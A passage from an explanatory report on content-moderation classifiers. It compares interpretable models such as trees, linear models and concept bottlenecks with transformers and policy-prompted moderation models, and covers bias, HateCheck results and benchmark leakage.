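A small tree can also take another classifier's output as one of its features. Păiș (2024), in *RACAI at ClimateActivism 2024*, tried this in a contest to find hate speech in tweets about climate activism. He trained BERT, a neural language model, and a simpler classifier based on TF-IDF. He gave both sets of predictions to a decision tree, along with the numbers of links, user mentions and hashtags. He hoped the tree's checks would show when BERT was likely to be wrong.

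The tree's F1 was 85.48%, slightly below BERT's 85.55% and above the TF-IDF classifier's 84.93%. Păiș entered only BERT in the contest. The tree split first on the two classifiers' predictions, then on the numbers of hashtags and links. He concluded that tweets with many hashtags and links were harder for both classifiers.

That is a useful clue, but the tree does not establish it. In the training data, hateful tweets averaged 0.26 links and other tweets 0.83. The tree may have learned only that hateful tweets contain fewer links, which would reveal nothing about BERT's mistakes. Its diagram was also too large to print in the paper. Where a path begins with "BERT labelled this tweet hateful", the tree does not explain that label.

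### Using a language model only during training

Singh and colleagues avoided this last problem by using language models to build a classifier but not to run it. For each check in their improved tree, they start with the best single phrase, such as "not good". They then ask GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, for 100 similar phrases and drop any that would make the groups more mixed. The finished check might be "contains 'not good', 'bad', 'poor' or 'dull'". This removes the limit of one phrase per check, and people can still read the result. Three doctoral students rated how well the added phrases matched the original, and the average for each dataset was between 4.2 and 4.6 out of 5.

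The linear model uses BERT to turn each phrase into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar phrases have similar numbers. Training finds one set of weights for those numbers, which determines each phrase's own weight. After training, the software stores the phrases and their weights in a table, so it no longer needs BERT for those phrases. The model can also calculate a sensible weight for a phrase that was not in the training data, such as "not very amusing".

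The resulting table is as easy to use as the one for comments A and B. A reader can see how much each phrase counted, but not why BERT's numbers led to that weight. On four datasets of reviews, financial news and tweets, the linear model was four to six percentage points less accurate than BERT itself.

Singh and colleagues also tried using the table for texts it classified confidently and BERT for the rest. When the table handled half the texts, average accuracy was about half a percentage point below BERT's. On a moderation site, however, this approach would provide no readable explanation for the difficult comments, whose authors may have the best grounds for an appeal.

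### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model uses a neural network to score each text it classifies on a set of named concepts. A simple model then makes the decision from those scores alone.

Suppose a network scores comment A 0.9 for "attacks a group" and 0.05 for "reports an event", and scores comment B 0.2 and 0.9. A logistic regression with a starting value of −2 and weights of 5 and −2 would give A a probability of 0.92 and B a probability of 0.06. If A's author asked for a reason, the site could say that the system classified the comment as an attack on a group. The author could dispute that classification, but nobody could trace how the network arrived at 0.9. If the network wrongly gave B the same 0.9 for "attacks a group", B's probability would rise to 0.67. The site's explanation would then accurately describe how the regression reached its result, even though the comment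 was not an attack.

Bogani and colleagues tested whether such concepts help people catch a model's mistakes. Participants judged whether emails were fraudulent with help from a model. The model used six concepts, including "time pressure" and "reply request", and a logistic regression. Overall, people who saw the concepts did not do significantly better than people who saw only the model's answer. But when the model was wrong, people who saw the concepts were correct in 68% of their judgments, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. A third group could change the concept scores and see the effect on the answer, but about a third of them never did.

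The model learned those concepts from emails already labelled for each one. Such labels are expensive to collect for hundreds of concepts. Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, instead asked Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, whether each adjective in a long list described a comment. The score for "hostile", for example, was the probability that Llama's answer would begin with "yes". Across five datasets of hate speech, trolling and replies to hate, logistic regression on ordinary text features averaged a macro-F1 of 0.51. With the adjective scores it reached 0.67, and the best neural network in the study reached 0.71.

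The researchers' own model averaged 0.685 with the same scores. They call it fully transparent, but its last step is a small neural network, and the model has about 76,000 trainable parameters. The logistic regression is only slightly less accurate and much easier to follow.

The adjectives can also describe the wrong text. In one example, the model's reasons for calling a reply hateful included "sexist", which described the message being answered rather than the reply. Comment B could cause a similar error, since "hostile" describes the remark on the bus but not the person reporting it.

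Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT list the concepts, including 208 for film reviews. Another program scored each training review on every concept, and the researchers then set a score to zero if the concept belonged to a different class from the review's label. This raised accuracy by an average of 3.5%, to about the level of an ordinary neural network. But a concept such as "gripping plot" could then have a nonzero score only in training reviews labelled positive. The network may therefore have learned to use it partly as another name for "positive", which would make the explanation less faithful than it looks.

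Other systems let the network find its own concepts. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, trained one to detect toxic comments. Its F1 was 0.708, compared with 0.716 for the same network without the restriction. It used about 22 concepts for a typical comment. Switching off the concepts that contributed most to a correct toxic label lowered the label's probability by an average of 0.35, while switching off the same number at random barely changed it, so the model relies on these concepts.

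The concepts' names are less reliable. A language model chooses them after training, based on typical phrases, and Ranjbar and colleagues warn that a convincing name can mislead people about what the classifier has learned. The concepts can also carry bias. Replacing one identity term in a comment with another still changed its toxicity score. An extra training step that adjusted how much each concept counted cut that change by nearly half but lowered F1 to 0.698.

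## Neural classifiers and language models

Most neural text classifiers are now transformers, a kind of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. BERT and the language models behind today's chatbots are both transformers. A linear model gives "vermin" the same weight wherever it appears, but a transformer's representation of the word depends on the words around it.

### Comment B inside a transformer

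The software first splits comment B, "My neighbour was called vermin on the bus today", into tokens, which are words or parts of words. "Bus" is usually one token, while a rarer word such as "vermin" may be split into two. The software then uses a table to replace each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. The smaller version of BERT uses 768 numbers per token. The network also receives each token's position, so word order can affect its output.

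At this stage, apart from its position, "vermin" has the same vector in comments A and B. A step called attention then mixes in the context. For each token, the network calculates how relevant every token in the comment is to it, and converts these relevance scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight = e^(relevance score) ÷ sum of e^(relevance score) over all tokens

In simplified form, the token's new vector is its old one plus the weighted average of all the vectors in the comment.

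In a simplified example with invented figures, each word is one token and each vector has only two numbers, the first for abuse and the second for reported speech. "Vermin" starts as (4, 0), "called" as (0, 4) and every other word as (0, 0). For "vermin", the relevance scores are 3 for "called", 2 for "vermin" itself, 1 for "people" or "neighbour", and 0 for the rest. The final layer is a logistic regression with a starting value of −3.7 and weights of 1 and −1.5.

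| Step | Comment A | Comment B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weight on "vermin" | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Weight on "called" | none | 0.56 |
| Weight on all other words | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| New vector for "vermin" | (6.44, 0) | (4.82, 2.22) |
| Total (z) | 2.74 | −2.21 |
| Probability | 0.94 | 0.10 |

A word list scores the two comments alike, but here the word itself has changed by the time the final layer scores it.

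One round of attention is not enough. The same arithmetic gives "They should be called vermin" a probability of 0.06, which is far too low. Real transformers repeat the process, 12 times in the smaller BERT and 32 times in Llama 3.1 8B, with further calculations on each vector between rounds. In an early layer, the vector for "called" can be updated with information from "should be". When a later layer updates the vector for "vermin", it then uses a different vector for "called" than it does in comment B. The final score is usually calculated from the vector for a marker at the start of the text or for the last token, which by then includes information from the rest of the text.

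A transformer can make this distinction, but training does not guarantee that it will, as GPT-4's false alarms in the test by Gligorić and colleagues showed.

### Training on labelled comments

Developers rarely train a transformer from scratch. BERT first learned to predict hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles, and most language models learn to predict the next token. Fine-tuning then continues the training on comments that people have labelled. For each comment, the penalty is −ln(probability the network gives to the correct label). If people labelled comment B as permitted and the network gives it a 0.70 chance of breaking the rule, the penalty is −ln 0.30, or 1.20. The software calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the penalty and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. Once the network gives B only a 0.10 chance of breaking the rule, the penalty is 0.11.

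As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, a classifier trained this way never receives the policy. It can only learn what distinguishes the comments that people labelled as violations from the others. If a site decides to allow quoted slurs, it has to relabel its examples and retrain the classifier.

### Putting the policy in the prompt

The newer method gives a language model the written policy and the comment, and asks whether the comment breaks the policy. Staff can change the rule by editing the text. According to Android Authority, Reddit's Rules Hub works in a similar way, and moderators choose whether it flags suspected violations or removes them automatically.

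The model's answer can also serve as a score. *Shieldstral* (2026), which presents a small moderation model built on Mistral's Ministral-3B, takes the raw values that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its next token and calculates

score = e^(yes) ÷ (e^(yes) + e^(no)).

If comment B gets 1.0 for "yes" and 3.2 for "no", its score is 0.10. The developers paired the same text with different questions so that the model would use the question and not just react to unpleasant text. For example, for a message about setting a house on fire while people sleep, the answer is "yes" for physical violence and "no" for a related category.

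*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on posts from the social network Bluesky, many of which contained images. Two of the researchers labelled 4,000 posts under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 with the full policy in its prompt, against 0.22 for Bluesky's own combination of software and human moderators. Every post Bluesky had flagged was a violation, but it had found only 12% of all violations. Gemini found 67% of them, and 55% of the posts it flagged were violations.

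Only 27 of those 1,000 posts broke the rules, so a few posts either way would noticeably change the figures. The answers also came from the researchers' reading of the policy, not from professional moderators. The gap in recall is still large, and Bluesky had missed many violations elsewhere too. Of 1,000 unflagged posts chosen because they resembled flagged ones, the researchers judged 35% to be violations.

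Models prompted with only the labels' names and descriptions flagged far too much, and adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved their flagging rates. Gemini did almost as well, with an F1 of 0.59, when it received past decisions instead of the detailed policy, but this nearly tripled the cost.

### Moderation models in late 2026

Meta's Llama Guard models come with their own categories. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that Meta made the first three versions by fine-tuning successive Llama language models to classify chatbot prompts and replies. The model card *Llama Guard 3 8B* explains that the third version outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and any categories violated, and that developers can use the probability of its first token as a score. Its hate category covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of characteristics such as race, so comment B should pass. Llama Guard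 4 also handles images, according to NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 for sites that want to supply their own policy. The model writes out its reasoning before giving a label, though that text may not reflect the policy. OpenAI tested it with several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the label was right under every policy. The larger version scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built from and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025).

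OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the model on complex risks. Written reasoning is also slow and takes a lot of computing power. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computing power, even though small classifiers first select some of the content that Safety Reasoner examines.

Other developers have therefore kept the written policy and dropped the written reasoning. *CoPE* (2025) describes a model that labels a text under any policy in less than 200 milliseconds, and its successor, Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, answers with a single 0 or 1. In *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) write that PolicyLM, from the company Musubi, scores a message on several categories at once and is fast enough for live chat. NVIDIA's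 *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* describes a model whose reasoning developers can switch on for difficult policies and off for speed.

| Model | Parameters | Source of the rules | Output |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | built-in categories | safe or unsafe, with categories |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 21 or 117 billion | written policy | label and reasoning |
| CoPE-B-A4B | about 26 billion | written policy | 0 or 1 |
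| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning | 4 billion | built-in categories or written policy | label, with optional reasoning |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | written question | score from 0 to 1 |
| PolicyLM | 1.7 billion | written policy | score for each category |

Anyone can download these models. Closed systems include OpenAI's Moderation API, which returns a score for each of its categories, and the language-model tools that Meta began testing shortly before March 2026 (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026).

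A specialised safety model can be worse at moderating posts than a general model. On Majumdar and colleagues' random posts, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, while the general Llama 4 model reached 0.44. Llama Guard was built to check conversations with chatbots, which may partly explain its low scores. Shieldstral was designed to accept any policy, but it flagged 34% of the random posts and had an F1 of 0.13.

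Perspective was for years the best-known toxicity classifier, and Jigsaw (2021), the Google unit that runs it, reported that it was handling 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw will switch it off after 31 December 2026 and will not help users move to a replacement (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). Outsiders already had trouble checking its old results. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) note in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw updated the model without numbering the versions or disclosing the changes, so researchers could not tell whether a comment's score had changed because the model had.

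### Why people cannot read these models

Size is the most obvious obstacle. The smaller BERT model has about 110 million parameters and uses most of them on every comment, while a linear model might use a few dozen weights on a short one. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model uses only some of its parameters for each token, but that is still 5.1 billion, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*.

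Size would matter less if each number had a meaning of its own. In the worked example, the first number stood for abuse and the second for reported speech. A network could store the same information as

first number = 0.6 × abuse + 0.8 × reported speech

second number = 0.8 × abuse − 0.6 × reported speech.

"Vermin" in comment B would then be (4.67, 2.52) instead of (4.82, 2.22). The two numbers together hold the same information, but neither stands for "abuse" any more. Real networks spread features over thousands of numbers in this way. They can also store more features than they have numbers, as Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed with small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). As a result, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

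No part of the network corresponds to the site's rule. When the prompt includes the policy, people can at least read the rule, but nobody can follow how the model gets from the rule to the label. Majumdar and colleagues tested two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, with the same Bluesky policy. Gemma labelled a crude insult about Christ as intolerance, while Qwen labelled it as merely rude.

Editing the policy can also have unintended effects. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) added a statement to the policy of ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, that reclaimed slurs are not violations. ShieldGemma's average score fell by 0.13 for posts with reclaimed slurs, as intended, but it also fell by 0.06 for posts that used the slurs as insults. A site using the edited policy would therefore miss some abuse that the exception was not meant to cover. A similar exception in AutoModerator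 would exempt only the posts that matched it.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers have had some success in detecting harmful content from these internal numbers. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a logistic regression that uses a network's internal vector as its features. In the two-number example, a probe could learn weights of 0.6 and 0.8 and recover the value for abuse, since 0.6 × 4.67 + 0.8 × 2.52 = 4.82.

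Probes need little computation because they reuse activations the language model has already computed. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combined them with other classifiers to detect attempts to obtain dangerous information from its chatbot. The system used one-fortieth as much computation as a baseline that ran a full classifier on every exchange, and it refused 0.05% of real traffic.

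A probe on Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 4,096 weights on unnamed numbers, so people can't read it as they would a table of words. It also shows only that the information is present in the model. The original classifier may have based its label on something else, unless the site uses the probe itself to make the decision.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to break a network's vectors into features that people can name. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild those vectors from a long list of features, only a few of which can be active at once. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature and give it a name, such as "insult" or "quoted speech". If this worked well, a moderator could have a short list of meaningful features instead of thousands of numbers.

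Sparse autoencoders have so far worked less well than probes. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both on detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. An ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of requests that were not in its training data. No single autoencoder feature could separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A combination of about 20 features worked on familiar kinds of requests but did distinctly worse on new ones. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that autoencoder features gave no consistent advantage over simpler methods across 113 classification datasets.

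The comparison matters for moderation because new kinds of abuse appear constantly. A site that chose the 20 named features would get a shorter explanation and, on this evidence, a less reliable detector. These tests used chatbot requests, so the gap could differ for comments. The concept network by Ranjbar and colleagues, which classified comments, lost very little F1.

### Bias learned from the data

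Neural classifiers can learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of abuse. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found this in a classifier trained on discussions between Wikipedia editors. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, and the classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The researchers reduced the problem by adding harmless texts containing the same identity terms to the training data, without making the classifier worse overall.

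In a linear model, an auditor could have found the problem by looking up the weight for "gay". A transformer has no such weight, so auditors have to write test sentences that differ only in the group mentioned and compare their scores. This method only finds biases that someone has thought to test for.

A related problem is that the labels in training data can be biased against African American English. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers trained on widely used Twitter datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in this dialect. In an experiment, people who were told a tweet's dialect were less likely to call it offensive, which suggests that many of the original labellers had misread ordinary speech.

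An interpretable model trained on the same labels would learn the same mistake. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found that plain logistic regression had higher rates of false alarms on African American English.

Chance and Chang (2026) found that language models still do poorly at telling reclaimed uses of slurs from derogatory ones. They used 300 posts that contained one of three slurs, aimed at Black people, gay men or women. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each post used the slur in a reclaimed or a derogatory sense. They compared these judgments with the output of eight language models and Perspective, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the slur aimed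 at Black people, it was negative for nearly every system, and the highest value was 0.04.

WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. That result is weak evidence of how well WildGuard does its intended job, since its developers built it to check requests to chatbots and these posts were not requests. That mismatch does not explain the general models' poor results. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

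The annotators had also been told to assume that the author belonged to the group in question, but a platform usually doesn't know whether this is true. The study used only 100 posts per slur and tested models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so it can't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform. It also tested single words, not African American English as a whole.

Developers' own tests also don't show whether a classifier will flag a harmless post because of its dialect. OpenAI, for example, reports that gpt-oss-safeguard does better than the model it was built from on BBQ, but BBQ tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it answers questions.

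## How much accuracy an interpretable classifier gives up

A site that uses a word list or a linear model instead of a language model can explain its removals but may make more mistakes. Researchers have argued since 2001 about whether interpretable models have to be less accurate. For moderation, the answer depends heavily on the kind of text.

### Breiman and Rudin

The statistician Leo Breiman, who helped invent a standard method for growing decision trees and later developed random forests, thought that accuracy and simplicity usually conflict. Breiman (2001) gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an F and an A+. Forests made fewer errors than single trees on all ten of his datasets. In letter recognition, a single tree got 12.4% of cases wrong and a forest 3.4%. He advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards.

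In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She describes a list of three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicts whether someone will be arrested again. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs that US courts use. When her team predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped the team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

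She proposed banning black boxes from high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would make organisations report how accurate an interpretable alternative is. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that deployers would rarely be able to use black boxes for such decisions if they had to prove that no comparable interpretable model existed.

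Rudin's evidence comes mostly from structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of past arrests. A comment has no such features until someone creates them. Rudin accepts in a later reply to Breiman, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), that neural networks dominate language and vision. Simple models perform about as well as complex ones on "noisy" problems, where the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. For example, two people with identical records may differ in whether they are arrested again, and a more complex model can't predict that difference from the records. Recognizing objects in pictures doesn't have this kind of noise, because a picture of a chair always shows a chair.

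Breiman's results partly fit this distinction. On diabetes data, where both methods misclassified about a quarter of cases, the forest was only 1.1 percentage points more accurate than the tree. But on a dataset of glass types, which was also hard for both, the forest was 8.4 points more accurate.

Moderation doesn't fit neatly into either group. It deals with language, where neural networks do best, but people often disagree about whether a comment is hateful, so the labels are noisy. That noise limits how well any classifier can score, but a word list has the further problem that it can't recognise a quotation.

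### Why a simple model might be just as good

Rudin's explanation for the success of simple models starts from Breiman's observation that many different models may predict almost equally well. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables from 30, and many of the resulting equations may have similar accuracy. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime.

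Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models that satisfy

model's error on the training data ≤ lowest error of any model considered + θ,

where θ is a tolerance that the researcher chooses. If the best model gets 8% of comments wrong and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that gets at most 9% wrong. Noisy data tends to make this set large. A large set is more likely to include complex models that a simpler one can closely imitate, in which case the simpler model may be nearly as accurate as the best.

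The argument shows that such a model may exist, but finding it can take a lot of computation. The argument also depends on simple models being able to imitate complex ones. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) applies it particularly to noisy data in tables.

A model that only counts words cannot distinguish "They are vermin, not people" from "They are people, not vermin", so it must give both comments the same label. If such pairs made up 4% of a site's comments, the model would get at least 2% of all comments wrong, however well its developers trained it.

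Semenova and colleagues suggest an easy way to check whether searching for a simple model is worthwhile. If several standard algorithms perform about equally well on the same data, the Rashomon set may be large.

### Classifiers tested on the same data

Two recent studies allow a direct comparison. *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (Abusaqer, Saquer and Shatnawi, 2025) evaluated 38 model configurations. *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (Nge, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared transformers with a traditional classifier built on Delta TF-IDF, a version of TF-IDF that gives more weight to words that help distinguish hateful texts from others. The table also includes two studies from the section on linear models.

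| Study | Data | Metric | Word-based classifier | Neural classifier | Language model trained on the data |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nge and colleagues, 2026 | Gab and Reddit, 55,111 posts | macro-F1 | 0.874 | RoBERTa 0.902 | gpt-oss-20b 0.912 |
| Nge and colleagues, 2026 | Stormfront, 10,944 sentences | macro-F1 | 0.558 | RoBERTa 0.811 | gpt-oss-20b 0.815 |
| Nge and colleagues, 2026 | Extremist groups, 34,183 tweets | macro-F1 | 0.412 | RoBERTa 0.480 | gpt-oss-20b 0.483 |
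| Abusaqer and colleagues, 2025 | Three datasets combined, 48,049 posts | F1 | logistic regression 0.890, tree 0.873 | RoBERTa 0.926 | – |
| Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues, 2025 | Average of five datasets | macro-F1 | logistic regression 0.51 | best network 0.71 | – |
| Older result: Păiș, 2024 | Tweets about climate activism | F1 | 0.849 | BERT 0.856 | – |

RoBERTa is an improved version of BERT. Scores from different rows are not comparable, because the data and metrics differ.

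The results of Abusaqer and colleagues support part of Rudin's case. When every algorithm received the same TF-IDF features, the best black box, a boosted-tree program called CatBoost, had an F1 of 89.6%. Logistic regression, the readable model, was 0.6 points lower at 89.0%. It scored higher than all the older kinds of neural network in the study, the best of which had 88.6%. Only the transformers did clearly better, at 92.0% to 92.6%. Complexity alone therefore didn't help much. The transformers also benefited from being trained extensively on ordinary text and from representing each word in its context.

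The single tree scored 87.3%, but that may underestimate what a tree can do. Rudin objects to judging trees by older methods that choose one check at a time. Newer methods search for the model with the lowest value of

share of training examples misclassified + λ × size of the model.

With λ at 0.01, the model gains another rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. These searches are already difficult with a moderate number of features, and raw text can have tens of thousands.

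Interpretable classifiers are nearly as accurate as black-box ones where individual words are good evidence of a post's label. In the combined dataset, 69% of the posts counted as hateful were tweets that the original labellers had called offensive but not hateful. A classifier could find many of those by learning swear words. The accuracy gap was also small for tweets on a single topic, climate activism.

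The gap can be large even when all the text comes from one community. The largest difference in the table is for Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. This is partly due to the threshold for labeling a sentence hateful. Only 11% of the sentences were hateful, and the accuracy and macro-F1 figures together imply that the word-based classifier found about a tenth of them, compared with roughly 63% for gpt-oss-20b. Nge and colleagues also report AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one. AUC was 0.819 for the word-based classifier and 0.924 for DeBERTa, another transformer. The word-based classifier therefore ranked sentences less well than DeBERTa, but better than its macro-F1 suggests, and a lower threshold would have caught more hate.

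The tweets from extremist groups contained a lot of implied hate, and every classifier did badly on them. Gpt-oss-20b was 75.7% accurate, while a program that never flagged anything would be about 76% accurate if the test data had the same mix of labels as the full dataset. The language model's seven-point lead in macro-F1 is therefore a poor guide to how useful it would be.

Language models can also do better when they compare texts in pairs than when they judge each text directly. In *Advancing Harmful Content Detection in Organizational Research* (2025), a system turned a language model's comparisons into ratings, much as chess federations rate players. On hate speech, it beat both direct judgment by a language model and logistic regression, though logistic regression did fairly well.

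A site that wants readable reasons can recover some of the lost accuracy with a concept bottleneck, which raised the score of Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues' logistic regression to 0.67. None of the studies in the table tested a dictionary. The closest evidence is that Wei and colleagues' ten-keyword filter had low recall and Hatebase had low precision.

### Testing one difficulty at a time

A single score can't show whether a classifier fails on threats, quotations or misspellings. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote *HateCheck*, a set of 29 tests that each isolate one difficulty. They chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. They made most of the 3,728 short texts in the tests by filling in templates such as "I hate [group]" with seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people. Many of the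 harmless texts differ from a hateful one by only a few words.

The researchers tested two versions of BERT and two commercial classifiers, Perspective and SiftNinja. This selection shows the percentage of texts that each classifier except SiftNinja labelled correctly.

| Test | Example | Correct label | BERT, two versions | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Open dehumanisation | "[group] are scum" | hateful | 91, 81 | 99 |
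| Implied hate | "[group] belong in a zoo" | hateful | 71, 61 | 85 |
| Numbers in place of letters | "sh1t" | hateful | 48, 44 | 68 |
| Swearing without hate | – | not hateful | 99, 100 | 98 |
| Negated hate | "No [group] deserves to die" | not hateful | 13, 12 | 4 |
| Counter-speech quoting hate | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful" | not hateful | 27, 33 | 16 |

These classifiers did worse than random guessing on negation and quotation, so a site that replaced an interpretable classifier with one of them would still have removed most of the counter-speech. SiftNinja correctly allowed 96% of the negated statements, but only because it flagged so little, and it missed every text of the form "[group] are disgusting".

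Newer language models do far better. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran HateCheck on four current models from Chinese developers. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful texts caught and the share of harmless texts allowed, was between 95.3% and 96.6%. One model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 texts that quoted hate to condemn it, but it still got 84% of those texts right, compared with 33% for the better BERT version.

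*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services with five million queries and found that all five missed implied hate and flagged too much counter-speech.

None of these studies tested a word-based classifier on HateCheck, but a linear model's fixed word weights limit how well it could handle quotation and negation. The best black-box models have improved since 2020, so a site that chooses an interpretable model probably gives up more accuracy on such posts now than it did then.

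The newer models' remaining errors can be hard to predict. Hy4 Preview classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. In sentences built from the same templates, it missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than hate against other groups. Adding a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not reliably fix this, and it made Hy4 miss more hate against immigrants, whom the definition did not mention.

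Some apparent errors come from HateCheck's definition of hate speech. All four models failed on the same 26 texts, 24 of which attacked individuals or groups that HateCheck does not treat as protected. "You are human garbage" is not hate speech under that definition, but many site operators would want to remove it.

### Why published scores can mislead

Researchers normally test a classifier on examples that they kept out of its training data. If information about those examples gets into training anyway, a problem called leakage, the score will be too high. This can happen when researchers duplicate rare hateful examples before splitting the data, so that copies of the same tweet end up in both the training and test sets. Arango and colleagues found in 2019 that errors of this kind had inflated some of the best published results for hate speech detection.

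In a 2026 study, Nge and colleagues added altered copies of texts to their training data, and the word-based classifier's accuracy on Stormfront rose from 89.7% to 98.2%, well above any neural network's score without such copies. They trained this classifier with ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the training data is used once to test a classifier trained on the rest. If they made the copies before dividing the data and took the score from these tests, the classifier was trained on close versions of many test sentences, which could inflate its accuracy.

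Leakage may also affect the newer HateCheck results. The texts have been public for years, so language models may have been trained on them. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) tested three open models on HateCheck and two other datasets. They could rule out earlier exposure to the data only for Flan-T5.

Even when the data is divided correctly, if a few users wrote most of the hateful posts in a dataset, a classifier can learn their favourite topics and do well on their other posts. Röttger and colleagues cite research that found hate speech datasets were biased towards particular authors and topics, and that classifiers did poorly when moved from one dataset to another.

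A classifier may also do best on the kind of text it was built for. *HateBench* (2025) tested classifiers on text written by language models and found that OpenAI's Moderation did best on text from GPT-3.5, the model it was designed to check. A site that tests a classifier only on last year's comments may not notice if the classifier does worse on new kinds of text.

Disagreement among the people who label the data makes scores less reliable in another way. Davidson and colleagues' labellers, for example, were unanimous about only a quarter of the tweets that a majority of them called hate speech. Suppose a share e of a test's yes-or-no labels is wrong at random. Then

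measured accuracy = true accuracy × (1 − e) + (1 − true accuracy) × e.

If 10% of labels are wrong, a classifier that is really 95% accurate scores 86% and one that is really 90% accurate scores 82%, so the gap between them shrinks from five points to four. If labellers all make the same mistake, such as misreading a dialect, a classifier that repeats it scores higher than one that doesn't.

HateCheck avoids most of this disagreement by using clear cases. At least four of five annotators agreed with the intended label for 99.4% of the original texts, and the researchers left out humour because people disagree about when it is hateful. A real moderation queue contains many comments that are harder to judge, so a model that scores 96% on HateCheck will probably score lower on real comments. Results also depend on how hate is defined. Melis and colleagues found that more detailed definitions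 sometimes reduced missed hate and sometimes reduced false alarms, depending on the model and the data.

Test data often contains far more abuse than a real site. Abusaqer and colleagues counted 83% of the tweets in Davidson's dataset as hateful, including those that were merely offensive. RoBERTa's F1 on the dataset was 97.9%, but a program that flagged every tweet would have scored 91%.

### What the gap means for a million comments

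In the combined dataset of Abusaqer and colleagues, 58% of posts counted as hateful. Estimating the effect on a site where 1% of comments break the rules requires converting the published precision and recall into separate error rates for comments that break the rules and comments that don't.

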